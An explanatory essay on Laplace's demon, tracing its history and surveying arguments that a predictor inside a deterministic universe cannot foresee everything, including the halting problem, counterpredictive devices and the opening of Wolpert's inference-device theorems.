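# Laplace's demon and the limits on prediction from inside the universe

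## What did Laplace claim, and what would a perfect predictor need?

Laplace's demon is an imaginary intellect that knows the laws of nature and the exact present state of the universe, and uses them to compute the whole past and future. The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace described it in 1814. He called it an intelligence, and later writers introduced the word "demon". Philosophers and physicists still use it to illustrate determinism, the thesis that the laws and the complete state of the world at one time fix its state at every later time.

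Since the mid-twentieth century, philosophers, physicists and mathematicians have studied predictors that are part of the universe they predict. They have proved that no such predictor can foresee everything, even if the laws of physics are deterministic and its computer is arbitrarily fast. The proofs rest on different assumptions, and some require much stranger circumstances than others. How much they would limit a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, depends on those assumptions.

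### An argument for probability

Laplace described a perfect predictor near the beginning of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 in English translation), which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795. He wrote that we ought to regard the present state of the universe as the effect of its previous state and the cause of the next. He then imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the situation of every being in it, and that was "sufficiently vast to submit these data to analysis". It could express the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atom in a single formula. Nothing would be uncertain for it, and "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes".

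The book is about probability, and Laplace uses the demon to explain why the subject is needed. If every event has a cause that determines it, chance cannot be a force in the world, so Laplace took probability to measure what a person knows. In his example, one of three urns, A, B and C, is full of black balls and the other two are full of white. Someone who knows only this should put the probability of drawing black from urn C at one third. Learning that A holds white balls raises the probability to one half, and learning that B does too makes black certain, although the contents of C stay the same throughout.

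Laplace cited astronomy as evidence that people could come closer to the demon's knowledge. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same body and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would be closest to the sun around the beginning of April 1759. Laplace rightly counted this as a success, although the comet reached that point on 13 March, about three weeks earlier than predicted. He thought a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that the two seem different only because of our ignorance. But he also thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the demon's intelligence. Popular accounts in which he promises a science able to predict everything omit this qualification.

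### Where the idea came from

Laplace already had the idea in his twenties. Marij van Strien's *Continuity, Causality and Determinism in Mathematical Physics* (2014) quotes a 1773 lecture in which Laplace imagined an intelligence that takes in all the relations between the beings of the universe at one instant and can determine their positions and motions at any other. He did not mention calculation in this early version, and introduced mathematical analysis in the version of 1814.

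Van Strien shows that Laplace could not have derived all this from Newton's mechanics. In mechanics, the force on a body gives its acceleration, and the resulting equation yields a single future only if it has a single solution for each starting position and velocity. Mathematicians only later worked out when this holds, Augustin-Louis Cauchy in the 1820s and Rudolf Lipschitz in 1876. Lipschitz's condition on a force F is that some constant K satisfies |F(x₁) − F(x₂)| ≤ K|x₁ − x₂| for every pair of positions. This rules out a force that changes infinitely steeply with position.

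Forces that break the condition are easy to write down, and Laplace's student Siméon Denis Poisson discussed some in 1806. For example, a body at rest at x = 0 whose acceleration equals the square root of x can stay there for ever, since its acceleration at x = 0 is zero. But the equation also allows the body to stay still until any time T and then move off, with x = (t − T)⁴/144 after T. The equation does not determine T. Poisson thought one should pick the sensible solution, in which the body stays at rest.

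Laplace supported his claim with a philosophical principle rather than a proof. The principle of sufficient reason, which he credited to Leibniz, holds that "a thing cannot occur without a cause which produces it". He applied it to people as well as planets. If someone acted in one situation and held back in another exactly like it, the choice would be an effect without a cause, which he thought impossible. So the demon could predict human decisions, including those of people who have heard a forecast of what they will do.

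Other writers had described similar ideas before Laplace. The Marquis de Condorcet, in a 1768 book that Laplace almost certainly knew, wrote of an intelligence that would have perfect knowledge of the system of the world from its laws and its state at one instant. Two years later the Baron d'Holbach imagined a geometrician who could show why each grain in a whirlwind of dust moves exactly as it does, and he extended the idea to every word and passion in a political revolution. The most careful version came earlier, in 1758, from the Jesuit mathematician Roger Boscovich, who took matter to consist of points acting on one another by forces. He argued that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict all the phenomena that necessarily follow from the points' positions, velocities and directions. *Was physics ever deterministic?* (Van Strien, 2021) reports the philosopher Boris Kožnjak's 2015 argument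 that Boscovich's version is stronger than Laplace's as well as earlier. It states explicitly that the forces must be continuous, and it exempts motions that come from "arbitrary will", which Laplace's version does not. *God and Boscovich's Demon* (Kožnjak, 2022) describes how Boscovich built an argument for the existence of God on determinism, whereas Laplace gave it a secular reading.

In the longer extract in *Laplace's Demon*, on the website Information Philosopher, Boscovich allows that the predicting mind might itself be finite, provided that the number of points was finite and that a finite description could capture the law of force. Leibniz had similarly conceded in 1702 that a finite mind could predict everything for a given period if the world were a finite collection of atoms obeying mechanical laws. He denied that it was, and so concluded that such prediction required an infinite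 mind. A finite mind, unlike an infinite one, seems like something that might exist inside the world, but neither man asked in these passages whether it could still make its predictions from there.

Laplace's version became famous only in 1872, when the physiologist Emil Du Bois-Reymond discussed it in a popular lecture. He imagined one immense system of differential equations that would give the position, direction and speed of every atom at every instant.

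### Laws, data and calculation

Laplace's demon needs exact laws, complete data and an unlimited ability to calculate. It could lack any one of them and still have the other two, and people who doubt that perfect prediction is possible are often thinking of only one.

For the laws to be exact, they must describe the forces correctly and allow only one continuation of each state. Poisson's example shows that Newtonian equations can allow more than one, in which case even complete knowledge of the present does not determine the future.

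Laplace said the predictor would need to know the forces and the "respective situation" of all beings, but he left out their velocities. They are easy to add, but prediction requires them. A ball two metres above the ground may be rising or falling, and its position alone doesn't show which. The data must also be exact, so the demon must know every position to infinitely many decimal places.

Of the demon's tasks, calculation was the one Laplace knew best from his own work. Nobody could exactly solve the equations even for three bodies attracting one another, and in 1772 he wrote that the equations for the motions of the heavenly bodies left no hope of a rigorous solution. He spent much of his career devising approximations. The demon would not need approximations, and it would never run out of time or memory.

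Some later impossibility results concern the data a predictor can hold, and others concern the questions calculation can settle. In the most surprising ones, the predictor meets all three requirements, but there is still an event it cannot correctly forecast.

### Determinism is not predictability

Laplace's passage combines two claims, determinism and predictability. Van Strien notes that he distinguished prediction in principle from prediction in practice, but never separated these two. Determinism is a claim about the world, while predictability is a claim about a predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Determinism* describes determinism, roughly, as the idea that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate every event. This definition doesn't require a predictor, so a universe containing only two stones circling each other could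 be deterministic. Predictability has no clear meaning until one specifies who is predicting, what, from which information and by what deadline. It also doesn't require determinism. A life insurer can forecast the number of deaths in a large city next year quite closely without any view on whether each death is inevitable.

In *Determinism and predictability* (1991), the physicist N. G. van Kampen argued that Laplace's determinism has no real content because no observation could confirm or refute it, whereas predictability is a matter of degree and depends on the phenomenon. He may be right that nobody could test determinism, but this hardly affects the impossibility proofs, which assume it for the sake of argument. Their conclusion is that a predictor inside the universe will miss some of the future even if the future is fixed. His point about degrees matters more, because a proof that prediction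 can't be perfect leaves open how good it can be.

Real forecasters also fail for two more familiar reasons, chaos and quantum randomness. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting data grow by a constant factor in each equal interval of time. If the error doubles every day, an inaccuracy of one part in a trillion ruins the forecast after about forty days, and an instrument a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only ten days. Chaos does not limit the demon, because its data are exact and an error of zero stays zero. Chaotic systems can therefore still be deterministic. On the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, however, the complete state of an atom fixes only the probabilities of what a measurement will show, so determinism fails and even the demon cannot compute the outcome. Other interpretations keep deterministic laws. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory,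 particles follow definite paths that experimenters cannot know exactly, and in the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome occurs. Physicists have not settled which interpretation is correct, but the proofs about predictors inside the universe do not depend on the answer.

### Outside and inside the universe

People usually picture Laplace's demon as an external predictor, one that sits outside the universe and whose forecasts are not events in it. An embedded predictor is a physical part of the universe it forecasts. Its forecasts take a physical form, such as ink on paper, a sound, or a pattern of charge in a memory chip, and they have causes and effects like anything else.

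Let A be a future event, such as whether a lamp is on or off at noon, and let P be the forecast of A that a predictor inside the universe prints at eleven. In a deterministic universe, the laws and the initial state fix both A and P, since printing is a physical event too. The forecast is correct only if P matches A, and determinism does not guarantee that it will. A predictor outside the universe can work out A and make its forecast match, because the universe's laws and initial state do not fix that forecast.

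The additional condition usually causes no trouble. An astronomer's printout about Jupiter has no detectable effect on Jupiter, so she can behave almost as if she stood outside the universe. The condition causes trouble when A depends on P. The extreme case is a counterpredictive device, which Ismael defines in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* as one designed to act against any prediction of its behaviour that is revealed to it before it acts. An external predictor could foresee the entire episode, including the embedded predictor's mistake.

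### The halting problem and the diagonal argument

Many of these results use a method from mathematical logic whose best-known application is to computer programs. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can predict how every program will behave. Textbooks usually present his result in a slightly later form, the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will ever finish on a given input.

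A program is a finite list of instructions. Some programs finish, such as one that counts to ten and stops, while others run forever, such as one that counts upwards until it reaches a number smaller than the last. It is often hard to tell which kind a program is. For example, a program could search the positive whole numbers for a cube that is the sum of two cubes, a fourth power that is the sum of two fourth powers, and so on for all higher powers, and stop when it finds one. It will never stop, but proving that requires proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Watching a program run can't show that it will never stop, because even after a century it might stop in the next second.

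Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker. Given the text of any program and an input for it, the checker always finishes and correctly reports either "stops" or "runs forever". Since programs are texts, the input can be the text of a program, even the one being checked, just as a program that counts words can count the words in its own text.

With the checker in hand, anyone could write a further program, which we may call the contrarian. It takes the text of some program as its input and proceeds as follows:

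1. It uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when it runs on its own text.
2. If the checker reports "stops", the contrarian goes round in an endless loop.
3. If the checker reports "runs for ever", the contrarian stops at once.

When the contrarian runs on its own text, the checker must report at step 1 whether that run will stop. If the report is "stops", the contrarian loops for ever. If the report is "runs for ever", the contrarian stops. Both possible reports are wrong, so there is no perfect checker.

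We can also write the same proof as a table, which gives the method its name. Each program has a row, each program's text has a column, and each entry shows what happens when the row's program runs on the column's text. The table is infinite, but three made-up rows are enough to show the pattern.

| | Text of program 1 | Text of program 2 | Text of program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | *stops* | runs on | stops |
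| Program 2 | stops | *runs on* | runs on |
| Program 3 | runs on | stops | *stops* |
| Contrarian | runs on | stops | runs on |

The contrarian reverses every entry on the diagonal, shown in italics, so it differs from program 1 in the first column, from program 2 in the second, and so on for every program in the list. But the list is supposed to contain every program, so the contrarian cannot be a program. Every part of it except the checker is ordinary programming, so the checker cannot be a program either. Georg Cantor used the same method in 1891 to show that no list can contain every endless sequence of two symbols. In general, a diagonal argument builds a case that differs from every member of a class by reversing each member's answer about itself.

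Logicians call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable when no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. The halting problem is undecidable, and a faster computer or a larger memory would not help, since the proof puts no limit on either. The result applies only to the full class of halting questions. Any single question has a correct answer, which is printed either by a program that always prints "stops" or by one that always prints "runs for ever". Each checker fails on a contrarian program built from that checker, but a different checker may handle that program correctly. Questions with a deadline are also decidable, since one can learn whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

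The contrarian defeats the checker because it contains a copy of the checker and can work out the answer for itself. Physical versions of the argument also need a link through which the thing predicted can come to depend on the prediction, and they differ mainly in what counts as such a link. David Wolpert's theorems of 2008 even drop the assumption that the predictor is a computer. If the checker were not a program and no program could consult it, as is the case with an external predictor, the contrarian could not be built and the proof would not apply.

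## Can a prediction be defeated by telling it to the thing predicted?

A very simple device can defeat a prediction of its own behavior once it receives the prediction. Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light that takes in a prediction of which light it will flash and then flashes the other one. An electrician could make one from two buttons and two lamps by wiring each button to the opposite lamp.

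Suppose Laplace's demon is inside the universe with the box. It has perfect data and unlimited computing power, and at eleven o'clock it must give the box a prediction of which light will flash at noon. The laws and present state of the universe already fix the colour, so a demon that knows both should be able to name it. But whichever colour it names, the box flashes the other. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

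Such a box can exist in a deterministic universe. A deterministic program can easily print 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1, and Ismael points out that Newton's equations allow a tabletop version. Determinism makes the box's response reliable.

The box is also easy to predict for anyone who doesn't have to enter their prediction into it, since only an entered prediction is certain to fail. A bystander who sees the demon enter "red" knows that the green light will flash at noon. The demon knows this too. It could write "green" on a hidden slip of paper and be right, or even say "green" aloud, provided that the box responds only to its buttons.

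### An equation without a solution

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, put the conflict into symbols. Let P again be the prediction, which the predictor prints at time t₁, and let A be what the device does at a later time t₂. Each is either 0 or 1, say 0 for red and 1 for green. The prediction succeeds only if

P = A

Two conditions then create the paradox. The revelation condition is that P reaches the device before it acts. The contrary response is that the device does the opposite of any prediction that reaches it, so that if P is revealed, A = not-P. When both conditions hold, the predictor can succeed only if

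P = not-P

Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation, and extra data or computing power cannot give it a solution.

Suppose the predictor is designed to print 0 whenever it finds no solution. It prints 0 at t₁, and the device does 1 at t₂. The initial state and the laws still determine both events, and the predictor may even compute them in advance. But it can't use that result to print a correct prediction, because if it printed 1 instead, the device would do 0.

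An external predictor has no such difficulty. Write U₀ for the state of the universe at the start, and P* for the external predictor's forecast. U₀ fixes both P and A, through two functions that Rummens and Cuypers call g and h. The external predictor therefore works with three equations:

P = g(U₀), A = h(U₀), P* = A

There are three unknowns, P, A and P*. The first two equations settle P and A, and P* is free to match A. In the example above the external predictor finds that P = 0 and A = 1, and correctly forecasts 1. The embedded predictor also has three equations:

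P = g(U₀), A = h(U₀), P = A

But now there are only two unknowns. The first two equations determine both, so the third may or may not hold.

An announced prediction can often still be correct, even when the action depends on it. If the device responds to a prediction P with the action A = f(P), a correct announcement is a solution of P = f(P). Rummens and Cuypers exaggerate when they regard solvable cases as exceptional. A device with two lights can follow only four rules, and only the contrary rule defeats every announcement. With n lights there are nⁿ rules, of which (n − 1)ⁿ have no solution, and that share never exceeds about 37 per cent. This only counts possible rules, and actual devices and people may follow some of them much more often than others. Still, the paradox requires a particular kind of response, not just a prediction that has effects.

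### Sixty years of argument

The debate grew out of the problem of free will. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predictor cannot fully predict itself, and in 1960 the British brain scientist Donald MacKay applied a similar idea to human choice. He held that even if the brain works like a machine, a person's choice remains "logically indeterminate" until they make it. According to Rummens and Cuypers, MacKay counted a prediction as true only if it would stay true whether or not the person heard or believed it. Hearing a prediction changes the brain, so no prediction of a choice could pass this test.

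P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans replied in the early 1970s that MacKay had built his conclusion into his definition of truth. They seem to be right, because by MacKay's standard it would not be true at eleven o'clock that the box will flash green at noon, although an external predictor could see that it will.

The philosopher Michael Scriven turned the matter into a puzzle about prediction itself. He was presenting it by 2 May 1963, when Patrick Suppes read the comments that became *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964) at a philosophy meeting in Columbus, Ohio. Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) starts from forecasts that defeat themselves, such as the pollster George Gallup's "Dewey will win". A forecast can do this without being announced. An insurance agent who refuses a driver collision cover because of his record reveals his prediction,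 and the driver may take more care and prove him wrong. Scriven then imagined a person who wants above all to falsify predictions of his own behaviour and can work them out for himself.

David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied in 1966 that he had overlooked how much calculation this would take, and I. J. Good returned to the speed of computation in 1971. Landsberg and Evans showed in 1970 that a computer could be the contrary party if it outputs 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1. Interest then faded, although *The spiteful computer* (Akin 1992) introduced readers of a mathematics magazine to a "determinism paradox". Rummens and Cuypers helped revive the discussion.

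In 2014 Josef Rukavicka published a proof less than a page long in the *American Mathematical Monthly*. Suppose a device can predict the future, he wrote, and you ask it whether you will watch television or listen to the radio this evening. Whichever it answers, you deliberately do the other, so the device is wrong. Rukavicka concluded that Laplace's demon cannot exist.

Richard Lipton, a computer scientist, quoted the proof on his blog that August and raised two objections. One was that it assumes free will, since Rukavicka says we are "free to choose the other option", and whether anyone is free in a deterministic world is the point in dispute. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but the argument does not need free will. A reader called Clifton restated it in the comments with a machine that says "no" when it hears "yes" and "yes" when it hears "no". If the demon is asked whether the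 machine's next word will be "yes", and the machine hears the answer, the demon will be wrong, even though the machine makes no choice. The machine is also a better example than a person, who might forget to contradict the demon or decide not to. Another reader imagined the demon predicting that you will spend the evening helping your daughter move out of her flooded house, which you might well do even after hearing the prediction.

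Lipton's other objection was that a prediction of tomorrow might take more than a day to compute. That is possible, but a demon that is still calculating when the event occurs hasn't predicted it either. The objection therefore defends only a demon that is never wrong but often finishes too late.

However, Rukavicka's conclusion is too strong. As Clifton noted, the argument rules out only infallible public predictions made on demand. Laplace never required his intelligence to tell anyone what it knew. If it is outside the universe, or inside but silent, the argument does not rule it out.

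### The race between predictor and predicted

Scriven thought a prediction could be defeated even if the demon kept it secret. He imagined a person set on doing the opposite of what is predicted, whom Lewis and Richardson later called the avoider. The avoider has the same information as the predictor and enough computing power to work out the same prediction before he has to choose.

Scriven's proof is by contradiction. Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the avoider will choose red. The avoider has the same information, so he can work out that the predictor expects red, and he chooses green to falsify the prediction. The information therefore implied something false, which contradicts the assumption. Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a false prediction or none at all. He thought an announced forecast that fails is no great threat to the predictability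 of behaviour, because the forecaster could have kept it quiet. This case seemed worse to him because the predictor can't derive a correct prediction even in secret: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

Scriven anticipated the suggestion that a third person, watching both parties, could predict everything. That person would succeed only if the avoider didn't know about him or didn't care. But Scriven also recognised that an avoider with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions at once. If the options are a red light and a green light, two predictors who name different colours cannot both be wrong.

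Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden assumption in the proof. The predictor must be able to finish his calculation, since otherwise his failure shows only that he was badly equipped. The avoider must also be able to finish, or he won't learn what to avoid. Scriven assumed that both could finish at once, which Lewis and Richardson called the Compatibility Premise. They saw no reason to believe it, because how much work each must do depends on how much the other does.

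A simple case shows how the premise can fail. Suppose the predictor and the avoider each simulate the other step by step, then need one more step to act on the result. If the predictor takes p steps and the avoider takes a steps, then p must be at least a + 1 and a must be at least p + 1, which is impossible.

The outcome depends on who can calculate more before the deadline. Suppose the predictor has time for a million steps and the avoider for a thousand. The predictor can follow the avoider's reasoning until the avoider runs out of time, see what he does without an answer, and predict that. If the limits are swapped, the predictor must guess, and the avoider can work out the guess and do the opposite. Reversing the prediction at the last moment does not help the predictor, because the avoider can work out the final prediction, including any reversals.

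Lewis and Richardson accepted that for any predictor there could be an avoider who defeats him, but for any avoider there could also be a predictor with enough computing power to succeed. Scriven's argument does not establish his stronger claim, that there could be a single avoider whom no possible predictor could predict. He could reach that conclusion by letting the avoider delay his choice for as long as he needs. But then the predictor may also take as long as he needs, and unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all, neither ever finishes. Lewis and Richardson refused to grant that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

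The avoider can also let chance decide, which doesn't involve duplicating predictions. If he tosses a coin to choose between two options, the predictor will be right half the time on average. Lewis and Richardson observed that this makes him only as unpredictable as the coin. He could use a quantum device instead, and if quantum events are truly random, even the demon could not foresee the result.

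In the version with the box, the demon's computing speed doesn't matter. The box only has to react to its input between t₁ and t₂. It doesn't need to simulate the demon or have any information about the universe. If it takes a thousandth of a second to respond and the demon must press a button an hour in advance, the box has 3.6 million times as long as it needs. A faster demon would reach its prediction sooner, but the prediction would still fail.

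Speed would matter only if the demon could choose when to reveal its prediction. Rummens and Cuypers consider a predictor that keeps revising its forecast and reveals it too late for the device to respond. Such a forecast could be correct, but it would barely be a prediction, since it would come almost as the event happened. They exclude this case by requiring a prediction at a definite time, early enough for the device to react.

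They also think the difference between the two versions is not really significant, since both lead to A = not-P. In one, a signal connects the prediction to the action, and in the other the two parties share a past from which the device can reconstruct the prediction. The equation is the same in both versions, but in Scriven's it holds only if the device finishes the reconstruction in time, which is what Lewis and Richardson doubted.

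Rummens and Cuypers identify a further mistake that matters more for determinism. Scriven confused what the information implies with what somebody can deduce from it. Implication is a relation between statements and takes no time, whereas deduction is an event in a brain or a machine and has effects. Complete information about a deterministic universe always implies what the avoider will do, and an external predictor could deduce it. The avoider could not defeat that predictor either. With no physical forecast to duplicate, he would have to work out from the state of the universe what he was going to do, and then do something else. No device can do that, because it would have to act differently from how it acts (A = not-A).

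### Why can't the predictor announce a fixed future?

All parties agree that P = not-P has no solution. They disagree about the underlying reason, and some doubt that there is one. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) describes a miniature universe that makes a good test for their proposals. Five dominoes stand in a row, with a heavy block that fits into either of two slots near the last one. At the start, a push topples the first domino. The last domino then falls too, unless the block is in the slot where it props that domino up.

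The predictor must place the block to announce what the last domino will do. Under the rules, the propping slot means "it will fall" and the other slot means "it will stand", so either prediction comes out false. The predictor knows every law and every relevant fact, and the calculation is easy, so the failure is hard to explain by missing data, unknown laws or difficult calculations.

#### Missing data

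Ismael's explanation is partly that nothing inside the universe can have complete information about the universe's state, which the demon needs. In Newtonian physics, even a long list of bodies does not fix the future unless one adds that there are no others, because another body might exert a force that changes the outcome. An observer inside the universe can keep collecting facts forever without observing that there are none left to collect.

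In special relativity the argument is more precise, because nothing travels faster than light. Suppose the demon speaks at eleven and the box is due to flash at noon. A burst of radiation that leaves a point 540 million kilometres away at eleven will arrive at half past eleven. It might disturb the box, but no signal from it can have reached the demon by eleven. An event's past light cone is the region from which light or anything slower could have reached it. The past light cone of the noon flash always includes events outside the past light cone of the prediction. So no one who still has time to predict the flash can have all the facts needed to be certain of it.

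Ismael thinks this is why determinism does not lead to contradictions. If the demon did have the total state, its prediction would in effect carry information from the future into the box's past, as in time travel stories. She compares this to John Earman's example of a rocket that launches a probe into its own past unless a safety switch is on. The probe's arrival turns the switch on, so the probe would be launched only if it were not launched. On her account, the structure of space and time prevents the demon from setting up such a loop.

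The argument does establish a limit on data, at least in special relativity. But it applies just as much to an ordinary lamp that receives no prediction, and people predict lamps successfully every day, so it cannot explain what is special about the box. Dorst adds in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the predictor might guess the missing facts correctly by luck, and the box would still defeat the prediction. He also describes a possible universe made of a finite grid of cells with labelled edges, where a simple rule updates each cell according to its eight neighbours. An inhabitant could visit every cell and work out the total state at some past moment.

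These objections don't refute the other half of Ismael's account. She says that every route from the facts about the past to the flash passes through the prediction, so the prediction interferes with the event it describes. This is also true of the dominoes, and it doesn't depend on light cones.

#### Unknown laws

Dorst argues that if a predictor has the past state right and calculates correctly, but the box still falsifies its prediction, the predictor must have been wrong about the laws. He asks why it could not have been right about them, and thinks the answer depends on what laws are. On one view, laws govern events and already exist when the predictor makes its forecast. On another, which philosophers call Humean after David Hume, laws only summarise everything that ever happens, including events after the forecast.

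Dorst argues that the Humean view explains the predictor's error. On this view, the laws summarise events, including the flash, so when the box flashes the other colour, it helps to make a different summary true. Someone who believes that laws govern events has no similar explanation, and must accept that a box which has not yet flashed somehow prevents the predictor from being right about laws that already exist. Dorst compares this to finding a stone tablet on which God has written the whole of history in plain English, and being certain to misread the line about the box however carefully one looks.

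He admits that his solution works only if future events do not yet exist, which is hard to reconcile with relativity. The solution also seems unnecessary, since the puzzle assumes that the predictor finishes a correct calculation and feeds the result to the box. A correct calculation from the true state of the universe has to include the predictor's own output. If it ended in "red", the box would flash green and the calculation would be incorrect, and the same goes for "green". So a predictor with the right laws and the right state will fail to finish, make a mistake, or feed in something other than what it has worked out. In the example from Rummens and Cuypers, it knows the laws perfectly well but prints 0 by default. The predictor can read the tablet, but it can't make the box agree with what it then feeds in.

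#### Computability

Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that the paradox is best understood through Turing's proof that no program solves the halting problem. The two arguments are similar, especially in Scriven's version, where the contrary party works out the answer for itself and reverses it, as the contrarian program in Turing's proof does. But Syrakos objects that undecidability arises only for questions without a deadline, whereas the paradox is about a known event at a known time, and the box only swaps two colours. Ismael similarly argues that being able to solve the halting problem would not help a predictor whose answer still goes to the device. So the two arguments share the diagonal step, but the undecidability of halting plays no part in the version with the box.

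Gijsbers also suggests that the result feels paradoxical because people tend to think it is always up to them whether to reason and predict rationally, whatever their surroundings. The box shows that surroundings can make a correct prediction impossible even for someone who has reasoned perfectly. This explanation seems right, and it does not depend on Turing's theorem.

#### Physical predictions and plain contradictions

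Rummens and Cuypers argue that the problem arises because an embedded predictor's forecasts are physical events, so P = A is an extra condition that the universe may not meet. Their argument applies directly to the dominoes, since placing the block is both the prediction and a cause of what happens next.

Dorst grants that the puzzle arises only if the prediction is a physical event, but says that this does not explain why the demon and the box cannot coexist. If he means that being physical is not enough to make a prediction fail, he is right, since most predictions are physical and many succeed. The explanation also needs the wiring, which makes each possible prediction cause its own failure, and with both parts it seems complete.

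According to Dorst, Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joven Joaquin hold that a correct prediction fed to a working counterpredictive device is a logical impossibility, and that a logical impossibility needs no explanation. Dorst replies that explanations are still worth having. For example, an unstoppable force cannot meet an immovable object, and by asking why, one learns that there is no greatest possible force. That is a good reason to look for an explanation, though in this case the explanation is short, because the contradiction follows from the description of the device in two lines.

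Syrakos thinks the puzzle persists only because it mixes mental terms with physical ones. He compares two instructions to the person with the dominoes. The first is to predict whether the last domino will fall and indicate her answer with the block, which sounds like something a well-informed person could do. The second is to place the block so that either it props up the last domino and the domino falls, or it leaves the domino unsupported and the domino stands. The second is obviously impossible, yet both instructions require exactly the same thing. The meaning of the block's position is a convention people added, and the game's designer chose one that conflicts with the physics.

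This removes most of the mystery. Ismael had similarly observed that one can describe the whole episode as a chain of causes without using the word "prediction". But Syrakos goes too far when he says that the paradox has "absolutely no implication" for the predictability of deterministic systems. He is right that it does not limit an external predictor. An embedded predictor, however, has to express its forecasts in some physical form, and it cannot always choose one that does not affect the event. A doctor who tells a patient what the patient will do next, or a pollster who publishes a figure before an election, is in the position of the person holding the block. In such cases the translation into physical language shows why a correct announcement may be impossible, but it does not remove the obstacle.

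Rummens and Cuypers' explanation explains the most with the fewest assumptions of these, provided that one adds that the device acts contrary to the prediction it receives. It needs no particular theory of space, time, computation or natural law.

### What follows for determinism

The paradox gives no reason to doubt determinism, because the argument assumes a deterministic universe and never contradicts that assumption. The demon feeds its prediction into the box, and the box flashes the other colour. The universe's initial state fixed both events, and so fixed the demon's failure.

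The argument does show that determinism doesn't imply that a sufficiently well-informed part of the universe could correctly announce any future event, though people often assume it does. Scriven drew a larger conclusion. He noted that philosophers often define determinism as predictability in principle, and said that his theorem proved determinism false in that sense. He preferred to define it by our capacity to explain events after they happen. But if "in principle" allows for an external predictor, his argument doesn't defeat the old definition. It does so only if the predictor must be inside the universe and in contact with what it predicts.

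The paradox also doesn't establish free will. The box has no free will, yet nobody inside the universe can correctly tell it what it will do. Rummens and Cuypers argue that unpredictability isn't necessary for freedom either. If somebody predicts that you will help your neighbour mend his shed tomorrow, and you see no reason not to, you can help him freely even though the prediction was right. They do suggest that people have what they call take-it-or-leave-it control over predictions they hear. A person who learns that a forecast is part of an attempt to manipulate him may decide to falsify it, but he might ignore or accept the same forecast from a friend. A deterministic brain could work this way. The paradox doesn't show whether such control amounts to free will.

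Syrakos would like it to be true that persons are not physical systems and have free will in the fullest sense, but he concludes that a person's defying a prediction would not prove it. If a man could read a perfect simulation of his own body and see that he was about to walk to the fridge, he might stay in his chair instead. A box with crossed wires can also do something other than what was predicted and shown to it.

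The limit applies only when a device receives the prediction in a form it can read, has time to respond, and reliably acts contrary to it. Making the forecast probabilistic only partly avoids the problem. Scriven pointed out that if a forecaster announces that someone will choose red r per cent of the time, that person can choose it (100 − r) per cent of the time, though this particular strategy does not defeat a forecast of 50 per cent. But most of the world does not respond to forecasts. Ismael notes that people who predict the tides in New Zealand can ignore the effects of their own predictions, while those who publish election forecasts cannot, because the forecasts influence who turns out to vote.

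## What do Wolpert's theorems prove?

The box with two lights defeats a prediction only if someone feeds the prediction into it. David Wolpert, a computer scientist with a background in physics, proved limits that don't require such a box. They apply to anything that answers questions about the universe it is in, whatever that universe's laws are. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) set out the theory and its proofs. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gave a simpler version and named the two main results the Laplace's demon theorems. The proofs are only a few lines long, and the definitions are the harder part.

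### Histories, setups and answers

Suppose that at nine o'clock a forecaster considers the question "Will it be cloudy at noon?", and at eleven she answers yes or no. Wolpert describes her by comparing the possible histories of the universe in a set U. Each history u in U covers all of space and time, obeys the laws of physics, and includes her considering a question and answering it. In a deterministic universe, each suitable initial state produces one such history. Only one history in U actually happens.

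A complete history u settles every fact, so any fact can be written as a function of u. The setup function, X, describes how the forecaster prepares in history u, including the question she considers, the data she has and any program she runs. The conclusion function, Y, gives her answer, with Y(u) = 1 for yes and Y(u) = −1 for no. A third function, Γ, gives the quantity in question, here the state of the sky at noon.

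An inference device is any pair of functions (X, Y) on U in which Y, the answer, is yes in at least one history and no in at least one other. The definition covers a person, a computer, or a telescope together with its astronomer. It does not involve speed, memory, or even cause and effect.

Many quantities, such as a temperature, have more than two values. Wolpert splits each of them into yes-or-no questions, one for every value. Write R(u) for the right answer to "Is the quantity equal to γ?", so that R(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and R(u) = −1 if not. A device weakly infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, it has a setup x such that

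Y(u) = R(u) in every history u where X(u) = x

The words "in every history" mean that once the device is in setup x, its answer must be right however the rest of the universe turns out.

Wolpert illustrates the definition with a universe that has only three possible histories.

| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 2 |

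Setup 1 guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is the quantity 1?" It occurs in histories a and c. In a the quantity is 1 and the device answers yes, and in c the quantity is 2 and the device answers no. Setup 1 would fail for the question "Is the quantity 2?", because the device would answer yes in a, where the quantity is 1. Setup 2 guarantees a correct answer to that question, because it occurs only in b, where the quantity is 1 and the device answers no. Each value has a setup that guarantees a correct answer, so the device weakly infers the quantity.

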